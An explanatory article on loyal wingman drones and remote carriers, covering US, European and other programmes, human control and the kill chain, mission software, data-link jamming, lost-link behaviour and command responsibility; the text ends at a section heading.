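# Human control of wingman drones and remote carriers in military air operations

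## What loyal wingmen and remote carriers are

A wingman drone is an uncrewed combat aircraft that works with crewed aircraft and flies itself under orders from their crews. The press often calls it a "loyal wingman", after the second pilot in a fighter pair, who flies beside the leader and protects the leader's aircraft. Most designs are jets, smaller and cheaper than a fighter, with room for sensors, jamming equipment or a few missiles. The United States buys its own under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). "Remote carrier" is a European term that France, Germany and Spain used for the uncrewed aircraft of their Future Combat Air System (FCAS), from small expendable craft to large reusable ones.

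Air forces have flown armed drones since 2001 and used self-guiding missiles for far longer. A wingman drone combines features of both. It carries weapons and flies without manual control, and the person giving it orders is often busy flying another aircraft.

### Telling it apart from other drones and missiles

Two questions separate a wingman drone from the machines most often confused with it: who steers it, and whether its owner expects it back.

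The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone, is a remotely piloted aircraft. A pilot on the ground, sometimes thousands of kilometres away, controls its flight over a satellite link while a second crew member works the sensors. The Eurodrone, which Airbus (2026) is developing for long surveillance flights, belongs to the same class. A wingman drone instead steers itself on a fighter pilot's orders. In *Everything you need to know about uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), Airbus distinguishes an aircraft that a person flies from one that a person "tasks". For example, a fighter pilot orders the drone to scan a sector, and its software calculates the flight path, runs the sensors and sends the results back to the cockpit. The distinction is sound, although Airbus is describing a product it hopes to sell.

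A wingman drone releases a weapon and flies home, whereas a cruise missile or loitering munition is destroyed in its own attack. A cruise missile also steers itself, usually along a route that planners load before launch. A loitering munition circles over an area until an operator or its own software finds a target, and then dives into it.

| | Who steers it | Does the owner expect it back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
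| MQ-9 Reaper | A pilot on the ground | Yes |
| Cruise missile | Software, along a planned route | No |
| Loitering munition | Software, or an operator over a link | Not once it attacks |
| Wingman drone | Software, under orders from a crew | Yes, though the owner accepts some losses |
| Small expendable remote carrier | Software, under orders from a crew | No |

Both tests have borderline cases. Software can fly an MQ-9 through takeoff and landing, but the aircraft still counts as remotely piloted because a person manages the flying for the rest of the mission. Crews can recover some loitering munitions that have found no target. These are still munitions because the aircraft is itself the warhead and is destroyed when it attacks.

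Expendable remote carriers are the hardest to classify. They take orders like wingman drones. They fly only once, like missiles, but their payload may be a jammer that harms nobody directly. They are probably most similar to air-launched decoys. "Remote carrier" is therefore a wider term than "wingman drone", and only the larger, reusable carriers fit both terms.

Defence officials often call wingman drones "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander can send them where some will probably be lost. They are still too expensive to be disposable. Defense Daily reports that the US Air Force is aiming for about $20 million per CCA air vehicle.

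### Why air forces want them

The American case for wingman drones starts from a shortage of fighters. US law requires the Air Force to keep at least 1,145 fighters assigned to wartime missions. In May 2026 it had 1,098, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). Their average age was about 27 years. The service was also short of pilots in fiscal year 2024, with 1,900 fewer than the 19,136 it said it needed. A wingman drone can put another radar or pair of missiles in the air without another pilot.

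The Air Force describes CCAs as an addition to crewed fighters, not a replacement for them. Its goal of 1,558 fighters by 2035 covers only crewed aircraft, and the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence bill both leave CCAs out of their fighter totals.

Another argument for these drones is their lower cost. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). At $20 million each, the gap would be wider, since the Air Force's 2027 request of $3.1 billion for 24 F-35s works out at roughly $130 million per aircraft. This comparison somewhat favors the drone, because $20 million is a target for the air vehicle, and the Air Force pays for the software that carries out its missions under separate contracts.

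Officials also expect to save on upkeep, because crews could train with the drones in simulators and leave the real aircraft on the ground. But pilots who train mostly in simulators will have less experience of how the drone behaves in the air, which matters when they have to judge whether to trust it.

The military argument concerns China, whose long-range missiles and air defences make it dangerous for American fighters to come close. A mixed force could swamp those defences with more aircraft than they can engage, and could operate from scattered bases. The drones would also take the most dangerous jobs. In an example from Airbus, a Eurofighter pilot sends a drone into heavily protected territory to destroy an air-defence site.

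### What they carry

The same airframe can do different jobs depending on what it carries. With a radar or an infrared camera, it can fly ahead and search, so that the crewed fighter behind it can leave its own radar off and stay harder to find. A jammer interferes with enemy radars. A decoy imitates a larger aircraft and draws attention or missiles away from the crewed ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that General Kenneth Wilsbach, the US Air Force chief of staff, expects CCAs to help partly by confusing enemy aircraft. A drone armed with missiles gives the formation more missiles to fire. For its planned Ravenstorm drone, Airbus lists precision-guided weapons for ground targets, medium- and long-range missiles for air targets, and jamming equipment.

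Most of the argument about human control concerns drones that carry missiles, but unarmed drones matter too. If a sensor drone misidentifies an aircraft and a pilot fires based on its report, the error began with the drone even though a person launched the missile.

### The American programme

The US Air Force picked two designs for the first batch of CCAs, which it calls Increment 1. General Atomics, the maker of the MQ-9, builds the FQ-42. Anduril, a younger defence technology company, builds the FQ-44, also known as Fury. In these names, "F" stands for fighter and "Q" for drone, and a "Y" in front marks a prototype. The prototypes first flew in August and October 2025.

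In June 2026 the service ordered both into production, four months early. It planned to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The figure of 1,000 dates from 2023, when an Air Force official described a notional plan to pair two CCAs with each of about 500 advanced fighters.

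In September, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported a more ambitious target of at least 500 CCAs by 2032, along with plans for 500 other new drones to succeed the MQ-9. If the June and September figures both hold, the Air Force could have to take delivery of some 350 aircraft in roughly two years. More likely, the new target also depends on faster production before 2030.

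Production has begun. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that by the end of July the first Fury built in Ohio had left Anduril's line and General Atomics had started manufacturing its own aircraft. The Air Force received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September, according to Singsit (2026) in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*.

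The software is further behind than the airframes. The Air Force buys its mission autonomy software, which determines how the aircraft carries out a tactical task such as searching an area, separately from the aircraft. It has approved six vendors. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing for the first orders, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned technical standard should let any vendor's software run on either aircraft. This makes bad software easier to replace. It also means that the Air Force has ordered the aircraft into production before choosing the main supplier of the software that will direct them in combat, and that a drone's behaviour could change from one update to the next.

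Weapons testing is at an early stage too. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The test is good evidence that an operator's command can travel through the drone to the missile and produce a launch, but not that the drone can find and hit an enemy trying to avoid it. In December, Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) reported a launch by the other design, the YFQ-42.

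### Australia, Türkiye, China and Russia

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian branch develops with the Royal Australian Air Force, first flew in 2021. In December 2025, seven months before the American test, it shot down a target drone with a live AIM-120 while working with a crewed fighter and a radar plane. The American test was therefore a first only for the CCA programme.

Türkiye's Kızılelma, built by the drone company Baykar, first flew in December 2022 and hit a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile in November 2025. It fits the definition less neatly because, although it can accompany F-16s, Baykar also presents it as an uncrewed fighter that can fly its own missions. The term "wingman drone" describes a role as much as a type of aircraft, so whether it applies to Kızılelma depends on who is giving the aircraft orders on a given mission.

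China displayed several uncrewed combat jets at its military parade in September 2025, and later that year its air force released footage of the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with crewed J-20 and J-16D aircraft. It is hard to tell from the footage how much the drone does on its own. Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a large flying wing, first flew in 2019 and has been tested alongside the Su-57 fighter. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently after its operators lost control of it.

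### What became of Europe's remote carriers

FCAS had three main parts: a new fighter, the remote carriers that would fly with it, and a secure data network, called the "combat cloud", that would link everything. Airbus led the work on the remote carriers, with the missile maker MBDA as its main partner. The whole system was due in service around 2040.

On 8 June 2026 Germany and France gave up on the joint fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had fought for months over issues including control of the fighter and the division of work. Drones had little to do with the decision. The two governments kept the combat cloud going under the FCAS name, but without the fighter that was supposed to command them, the remote carriers lost their place in a joint programme.

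National and company projects have taken over, and those in Germany began before the collapse. The German air force wanted to have an uncrewed companion for its fighters well before 2040, and Airbus offered a concept called Wingman in *Unmanned escort for manned fighter jets* (2024). Airbus has since ended Wingman's development and turned to the Ravenstorm, hoping to meet Germany's wish for such drones in the early 2030s, according to Onalert's *Η Airbus βάζει τέλος στην ανάπτυξη του Wingman* (2026).

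For the years before that, Airbus is installing its own mission system in an American drone, the Kratos XQ-58 Valkyrie. It has acquired two, planned their first flights for later in 2026 and aims to have the type operational with the German air force by 2029, at first for experiments and attacks on ground targets. The Ravenstorm is instead a new design, 13 metres long, that would also fight other aircraft. The German company Helsing had already shown its CA-1 Europa, so SOFX's *Airbus launches Ravenstorm combat drone as Europe's joint fighter plan collapses* counts the Ravenstorm as the second European-developed design on public display. Boeing and General Atomics are competing for the same customers, according to Industrial News' *Airbus advances Ravenstorm combat drone programme*.

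In 2024, France announced its own plan for a stealthy combat drone to accompany an upgraded version of its Rafale fighter in the 2030s. The drone would draw on Dassault's earlier nEUROn demonstrator. The Netherlands, which was never part of FCAS, agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs with the United States, according to Air Combat Command, the US command responsible for fighter units.

All of these are large, reusable aircraft, so they replace only the larger types that the term "remote carrier" covered. Germany has yet to decide which new fighter they will eventually work with. An Airbus-led group of eight companies wants to build one, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. By late November Berlin was weighing a late entry into the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme against a partnership with Sweden and Spain, according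 to hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026). For many years, then, Eurofighter pilots will command Germany's drones from a cockpit designed long before anyone expected them to control other aircraft.

### The kill chain and the loop

Military planners divide an attack into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a wingman drone is flying ahead of a fighter. Its radar picks up an unknown aircraft (find). The drone or the crew establishes what and where the aircraft is (fix), and the sensors keep following it (track). Someone chooses a weapon, checks any restrictions and obtains approval to attack (target). A missile leaves the drone (engage), and the crew checks whether it hit (assess).

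Software can do a great deal in some steps and nothing in others, so calling a drone "autonomous" conveys very little unless the speaker says which step they mean.

The same caution applies to the best-known terms for human control. A person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for their approval before acting. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. Some ship-defence guns work this way in automatic mode, because an incoming missile leaves no time to ask for approval. A person is *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene once the machine has started.

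Whether a human is in the loop depends on the step in question. With an ordinary AIM-120 missile, the pilot is in the loop for the launch, but in the last part of its flight the missile homes on the target with its own radar and the pilot can no longer control it. Few people regard that as a loss of human control, since the pilot chose the target seconds earlier and the missile has very little opportunity to find another.

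The delegated part can be longer with a wingman drone. The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides on a release. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says in the same announcement that the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the operator approves a particular shot and software carries out the steps around it, but harder to reconcile if the pilot approves only parameters, such as an area and a type of target, and software picks the target aircraft. US policy separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapon systems at about this point.

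### Rules of engagement and the law

Rules of engagement are orders from a government or a military commander that state when, where and against whom forces may use their weapons. They can be stricter than the law but never looser. In air combat they often set how sure a pilot must be of a target's identity. One set of rules may allow a long-range shot at a radar contact that two independent sources have identified as hostile, while another requires the pilot to see the aircraft first. A commander who sends out wingman drones must either turn these rules into limits that software can apply or leave the judgement to a person.

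The law of armed conflict underlies these orders. Three of its duties matter most here, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains the fullest treaty statement of them.

**Distinction** requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A fighter on its way to bomb a city is a military objective, but an airliner that has strayed off course and is not answering its radio normally is not, even if the two look similar on radar.

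Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Shooting down a bomber over a crowded suburb is therefore a different decision from shooting it down over the sea. No formula converts lives into military advantage, so the law relies on the judgement of a reasonable commander. Proportionality seems to be the duty that software is least able to take over.

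The rule of **precaution** requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot in the cockpit can do this by holding fire. If jamming cuts a drone's data link after it has received its orders, the people who gave those orders may learn of the mistake but be unable to recall the drone.

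## How crews direct drones they do not fly

To control a wingman drone, a person needs a radio link, a way to enter orders, and onboard software that turns those orders into flight. A person can have this control without the authority to use it. For example, a technician at the airbase may be able to send a drone the same orders as the fighter pilot leading it but have no right to do so.

### Steering, waypoints and intent

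In the oldest method, the operator steers the drone with a stick and throttle. A radio link carries the inputs to the aircraft and returns a camera picture. Over a satellite link, the round trip can take a second or more. That delay is acceptable for a Reaper pilot circling above a road, but too long for a pilot trying to out-turn another fighter.

Waypoints make the delay matter much less. The operator enters a list of positions, with a height and speed for each, and an autopilot flies between them. Crews of the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, work this way with a keyboard and mouse. The method suits routes that planners can draw in advance, but in air combat someone would have to redraw the route every time an enemy aircraft turned.

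An intent-based command gives a drone a task and limits, and leaves the manoeuvres to its software. A pilot might order a drone to patrol between two points, stay above 8,000 metres, keep its radar off and report anything approaching from the east. The software chooses the turns, the speeds and where to point the infrared camera. Air Combat Command slides describe CCAs as "Battle Managed" and not "Flown". One of Anduril's chief engineers told a conference that the company deliberately did not design its Fury around a stick and throttle, according to Aerospace America (2026).

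| | What the person sends | What the software works out | If the link drops for a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stick and throttle | Continuous control movements | How to keep the aircraft stable | Nobody is steering, so an automatic routine must take over |
| Waypoints | Positions, heights and speeds | How to fly from one point to the next | The drone continues along the route |
| Intent-based command | A task and its limits | Route, timing, sensor use and manoeuvres | The drone can continue the task and react to changes |

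In practice, crews mix these methods. In an early 2026 test, an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20, a jet drone that General Atomics uses for experiments, to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly patrols and simulate attacks, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). An order to change a waypoint leaves the software far less to decide than an order to "defend this area". Press releases may call both orders "high-level", so it is useful to ask how much each order in a test left to the software.

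Leaving details of an order open is risky with a drone, because its software can fill the gaps only in ways that its developers programmed or trained into it. A human wingman fills them from training and from a sense of what the leader wants. If the patrolling drone's infrared camera failed just as a raid approached, the drone might obey the order to keep its radar off and detect nothing, unless somebody had foreseen the case. A human wingman in the same position would probably turn the radar on or ask to.

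### Flight software and mission software

The mission autonomy software that the Air Force buys separately runs on top of flight autonomy software, which keeps the aircraft flying safely along a route. If the mission software calls for a hard left turn, the flight software calculates how to move the control surfaces and should keep the turn within the airframe's limits. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. He commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how the US Air Force will use its CCAs.

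The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, makes mission software interchangeable by specifying how the two layers must exchange information. Aircraft makers are responsible for fitting the layers together, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) sets out a companion standard that gives aircraft, sensors and command systems a common message format.

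Estimates of how quickly software can move between aircraft vary. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says software can be swapped "in hours rather than months". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Ben Bradley of Shield AI says it takes weeks to fit the company's program to a new aircraft. Both may be right if the first installation takes weeks and later swaps take hours.

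Anduril switched its YFQ-44A drone between two companies' mission software during a flight on 24 February 2026. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a test area, where Anduril activated Shield AI's Hivemind. Hivemind worked through a series of test cards, which are short exercises planned in advance. Anduril then switched to its own software, Lattice, and repeated the exercises before the aircraft flew home.

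The sortie is good evidence that the layers are separate, since one mission program stopped and another took over while the aircraft stayed safely in the air. It is weaker evidence that software can move freely between companies, because Lattice's maker also built the aircraft. Hivemind's wider record is better evidence of that, since the software has flown General Atomics' MQ-20, several Kratos drones, a version of an Airbus helicopter and a Northrop Grumman test aircraft called Talon IQ. But as of February, Shield AI had flown General Atomics' CCA only in simulation. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick was the mission software that flew the actual aircraft, carrying out orders from an operator on the ground for more than four hours.

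The exercises were also basic. Jensen compared the software to a student pilot who must first show they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force split the software mainly so that vendors can update mission software often without reassessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly. This is useful, but the standard only ensures that the two layers can exchange messages. An update could leave the aircraft airworthy and still change which of two contacts it turns towards first. Jensen says the vendors' programs are neither the same nor equal, so a pilot who has trained with one could misjudge another. The Air Force does give vendors a reason to listen to its pilots, because it will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets the pilots' needs.

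### A sortie from launch to landing

Air Combat Command's outline of a CCA mission and what crews have tried in tests together give a fair idea of how a sortie would run.

Maintenance staff first prepare the aircraft and launch it. In an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, members of the Experimental Operations Unit prepared and controlled every YFQ-44A flight without engineers or test pilots, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Anduril says it trained the maintainers and operators within a week and that a single maintainer could ready the aircraft for its next flight. Those are the company's figures from a planned exercise, so preparation may take longer at wartime bases. Near the airfield, air traffic controllers or the drone's own software direct the aircraft while a person monitors it.

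The drone then flies itself to a meeting point. Staff at command centres track its position but need not direct it unless something changes.

Control then passes to a fighter. The Air Force plans for several controllers with different roles, so someone on the ground might manage the drone's departure and a fighter pilot might direct it in combat. The pilot's equipment sends a request for control, the current controller releases the drone, and the drone sends back a message confirming who now controls it. If that message is lost, both people may believe they have control, or each may believe the other has it. The chain of command determines who is entitled to take control.

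In the F-22, pilots have sent tasking orders from a tablet-like screen connected to the jet's existing systems, according to Defence Connect's *US Air Force, Lockheed Martin, General Atomics demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming*. The pilot might draw a search area on a map, choose a task from a menu and press send. The fighter's radio then transmits the order as a short digital message. In an October 2025 test with an MQ-20, each aircraft carried a software-defined radio, which engineers can reprogram for new signals, according to StratPost's *F-22 Commands Drone During LMT, GA-ASI MUM-T Tests*.

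A useful reply from the drone would report that the order arrived, whether the drone can carry it out, and what the drone will do next. The last of these matters most. If a pilot in a hard turn marks the wrong valley on the tablet, the drone will accept the order because the order itself is valid. Only a display of the drone's planned route would show the pilot the mistake in time.

In Air Force flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, pilots in an F-15E and an F-16 worked with XQ-58 drones, which stood in for CCAs. The test team recommended ways for the cockpit to display the drone's status and its software's planned actions. The team also required the software to get permission before each simulated shot.

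When the task is done, the pilot hands the drone back and it flies home to land. Fighter crews then go over every decision in a debrief. Jensen wants to be able to ask a large language model what the drone's software did at a given moment and why. In *Human AI Mission Debrief Enters Air Force Through Arcade*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes its tool for pilots to query flight data and mission information afterwards. Records of position, sensor readings and orders are solid evidence, but a language model's explanation of why the drone turned left is less reliable, because the model may produce a plausible story that doesn't match what the mission software computed. Pilots could then trust the drone for the wrong reasons.

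### The October 2026 test

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight, the first time an F-22 crew had controlled a CCA design in the air. The two jets took off from Edwards and met in the air, and the pilot sent the drone an updated mission plan over a tactical data link, according to Anduril's account as reported by 曾 (2026) in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*. The drone's software carried out the pilot's orders as they arrived, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

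The test went further than that summer's flights, in which CCAs flew beside crewed fighters that were not controlling them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). A photograph of a fighter and a drone in formation therefore does not show that the fighter is controlling the drone. The choice of fighter also matters because the Air Force will pair its CCAs with the F-22 first and is only considering the F-35, F-15 and F-16.

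Most of the pieces had worked separately before. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had directed the MQ-20 through a mock mission over Nevada, in a demonstration that General Atomics paid for with its own money, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. At Eglin, the F-16 and F-15E pilots each controlled two XQ-58s, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. The later account in Aerospace America mentions two XQ-58s in total, so the pilots may have taken turns with the same pair.

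The October flight showed that the chain from an F-22 cockpit to a CCA's mission software worked once, with one drone in simulated combat. A single demonstration can't show how often an order would fail, or how a pilot would cope with several drones while under attack. It also reveals little about performance under jamming, which an enemy would use first.

Air Force budget documents describe the cockpit tablets and cabling as interim, according to 曾, while Lockheed Martin develops permanent controls for the F-22 and F-35. Emerald Flag, an exercise planned for December 2026, should be a harder trial, in which the Air Force intends to use CCAs alongside crewed aircraft on a larger scale.

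### What software has done in air combat

Sending the order is only half of control. The software also has to be able to carry it out against an opponent.

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides. DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt to run experimental flight software. Machine-learning programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two jets came within about 600 metres of each other. DARPA reported that the safety pilots, who were aboard the X-62A throughout, never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

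European companies have tested software at longer distances. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter on three sorties. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in simulated combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and attack with missiles, and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. On the third sortie the opponent was a real Gripen D. The pilot in the Gripen E could take back control, and no missiles were fired.

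Autonomy software now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA's next aim is combat beyond visual range. One reason is that modern fighters carry missiles that can hit aircraft tens of kilometres away, and a wingman drone sent ahead of its fighter would do most of its work at those distances.

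Longer distances also make the problem harder for software. A dogfight is mostly a matter of physics. Each side can see the other, and a bad turn has consequences within seconds, so a program can practise millions of times in a simulator and learn lessons that hold in real flight. Beyond visual range, each side has incomplete information. The opponent may have switched off its radar, may be jamming, or may be a decoy. A pilot has to guess how far the enemy's missiles reach and when to turn away, and may learn minutes later that the guess was wrong. Much about the enemy's radars and missiles is secret, so the simulator's builders have to rely partly on assumptions. If those are wrong, a program could learn tactics that win only in the simulator.

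Work on this next step has already begun. The Eglin team has flown XQ-58s in one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, using programs that ranged from fixed rules to deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. In December 2025 the US Navy used a virtual F/A-18 to direct two real drones in defending patrol areas against two simulated intruders, according to ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. In November 2026 Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs running Hivemind had flown in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics against aircraft.

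These flights show that the software can fly the manoeuvres and coordinate more than one drone. But a simulated intruder is an easier opponent than a real one because it behaves as its programmers expected, and none of the flights tested the software against an enemy doing everything possible to deceive it.

### The data link

Everything a crew does with a wingman drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can disrupt. Major Trent McMullen, who leads part of the XQ-58 testing at Eglin, says the hardest part of the work has been fitting the software to older hardware and data links, not creating the combat programs.

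Distance sets the outer limit. Most tactical links need a clear line between the two antennas, and the curve of the earth eventually gets in the way. A common approximation for the greatest possible range in kilometres, with the antenna heights *h* in metres, is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Two aircraft at 10,000 metres could in principle communicate directly by radio up to about 820 kilometres apart. If the drone drops to 100 metres to hide from radar, the limit falls to about 450 kilometres. A ground antenna 10 metres high can reach the low-flying drone only up to about 54 kilometres away, so beyond that an aircraft or a satellite has to relay orders to the drone. Real ranges are often shorter because the signal weakens with distance.

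Jamming means drowning the signal in noise at the receiver. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so, other things being equal, the strength of the jamming relative to the order is

J/S = (jammer power ÷ sender power) × (distance to sender ÷ distance to jammer)²

Wingman drones are attractive because they can go first into dangerous airspace, but that is also where their link to the fighter is weakest. Suppose a fighter is 150 kilometres from an enemy jammer that transmits with the same power as the fighter's radio. If the drone flies 20 kilometres ahead, towards the jammer, the fighter's orders reach it about 42 times more strongly than the jamming. If it flies 100 kilometres ahead, it is only 50 kilometres from the jammer, and the jamming is four times stronger than the orders.

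The same calculation shows that jamming can block the crew's orders without blocking the drone's reports. In the second case, the fighter is still 150 kilometres from the jammer, so the drone's reports reach it at a little over twice the strength of the noise. The crew might see the drone on their screen, apparently working normally, while their orders fail to reach it. Antennas that concentrate the signal in one direction and radios that hop between frequencies can greatly extend the link's range, but a drone close to the jammer is still at a disadvantage.

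Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. To send a drone false orders, an enemy would have to defeat the encryption that protects the link, which is very hard if the military handles its keys properly. It is usually easier to imitate satellite navigation signals so that the drone miscalculates its position, although military receivers have some protection. In 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed to have brought it down by electronic means. American officials blamed a malfunction. The cause remains unsettled, which illustrates how hard it can be to tell afterwards why a drone went astray.

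Finally, a radio transmission can reveal the sender's position. An enemy receiver can work out the direction of a signal, and two or more can locate its source. This is a particular problem for the F-22, which depends on staying hidden. Intent-based command helps because an order to search an area takes one short message, while steering by hand needs a continuous exchange. The drone's replies are harder to keep short. A pilot who wants to check a target's identity from the drone's camera needs pictures, which take much longer to send than a line of text.

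### What the drone does when the link fails

A drone has lost link when the data connection to its controllers fails or is jammed. Before takeoff, planners give the drone instructions for what to do if this happens. It might climb to regain line of sight to the fighter, return to the last place where the link worked, circle at an agreed point, continue its task or fly home.

Each choice has a drawback in combat. A drone that circles is easy to shoot down, one that flies straight home may lead the enemy to its base, and one that continues its task may act on outdated information. The right choice also depends on the payload. A drone with a jammer might sensibly continue for a few minutes to protect the aircraft behind it. Whether an armed drone may still fire depends on weapons policy as much as engineering.

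Planners must also decide how long a drone should go without a signal before it treats the link as lost. Links often fade briefly, for instance when an aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna, so a drone that reacts after two seconds will keep abandoning its task. But if it waits two minutes at 900 kilometres an hour, it will fly 30 kilometres before reacting, which near a border could take it into another country.

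Programmed behaviour can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base automatically, but because of a software fault it flew on for about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control through another ground station.

When a fighter crew loses its link to a drone, the crew has to remember the drone's instructions and trust that it is following them. If two drones in a formation have different instructions or software versions, the crew has a lot to remember in the middle of a fight. It seems sensible to give every drone on a mission the same simple lost-link plan, even where a more complex one would work slightly better.

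### What carries over from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence of how jamming affects drones in combat, though most of it comes from small propeller-driven drones. Pilots wearing goggles steer the most common attack type through a video link. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major cause, but weather, poor manufacturing and pilot error also contributed.

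Both armies have responded by making the drones less dependent on radio. Some drones now trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the orders, which radio jamming can't affect. Others carry a small computer that steers near the end of the flight. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even after the video breaks up. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures probably come from favourable conditions and from people with a stake in the technology, but half that improvement would still explain why both sides want it.

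Researchers often call this "last mile targeting". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for help with aiming in systems that have limited autonomy or lose contact with their operators. The paper also argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another. Success with one kind may not carry over to another either.

Some of the Ukrainian experience clearly does not transfer to jets. A jet flying hundreds of kilometres cannot trail a fibre. Small drones also lose their link even without enemy interference, because trees and buildings block the signal as they dive towards a target. A jet at 10,000 metres rarely has that problem. It can also carry better radios, better antennas and navigation equipment that works without satellites, all of which would cost more than a small drone.

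The more important difference is what the software has to do. In Ukraine, a person has usually chosen the target before the software takes over for the last seconds of the attack. Air-to-air missiles have done much the same for decades. A wingman drone that loses its link 100 kilometres ahead of its fighter might have to search, identify other aircraft and avoid missiles for many minutes. Software's ability to follow a chosen tank across a field is weak evidence that it can do these tasks.

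Ukrainian and Russian engineers moved guidance on board their drones because jamming made radio control unreliable. An air force that met strong jamming would have the same reason to let its drones do more on their own. American collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) already have software that can continue a task without the radio link, so giving them more autonomy might require only different instructions before takeoff rather than new aircraft.

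## Who commands the drone and who answers for its actions

One person chooses the instructions a drone carries at takeoff, a different person is usually directing it an hour later, and neither of them necessarily commands it.

### Command, control and supervision

Command is lawful authority over a military force and responsibility for what that force does. A commander can delegate much of the authority but stays responsible for how others use it. Control of a drone is the practical ability to direct it. Supervision means watching the drone, and possibly being able to stop it, without setting its task. On a single sortie, a general might command the force, a fighter pilot might control the drone, and a sergeant might supervise it by following its track on a screen.

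American military writers use the word "control" inconsistently. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), control means a commander's authority to employ forces. When officers direct aircraft by radio, the doctrine calls it battle management instead. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an airpower think tank, uses "control" in its everyday sense of telling forces what to do.

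The difference between the right to direct a drone and the ability to do so could matter in a written order. "Control of the drone passes to the second fighter at 14:10" might mean that the second pilot now has the right to decide what to use the drone for, or only that the drone will accept messages from that pilot's tablet. Using "authority" for the right and "control" for the ability would avoid this ambiguity.

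### From the general to the flight lead

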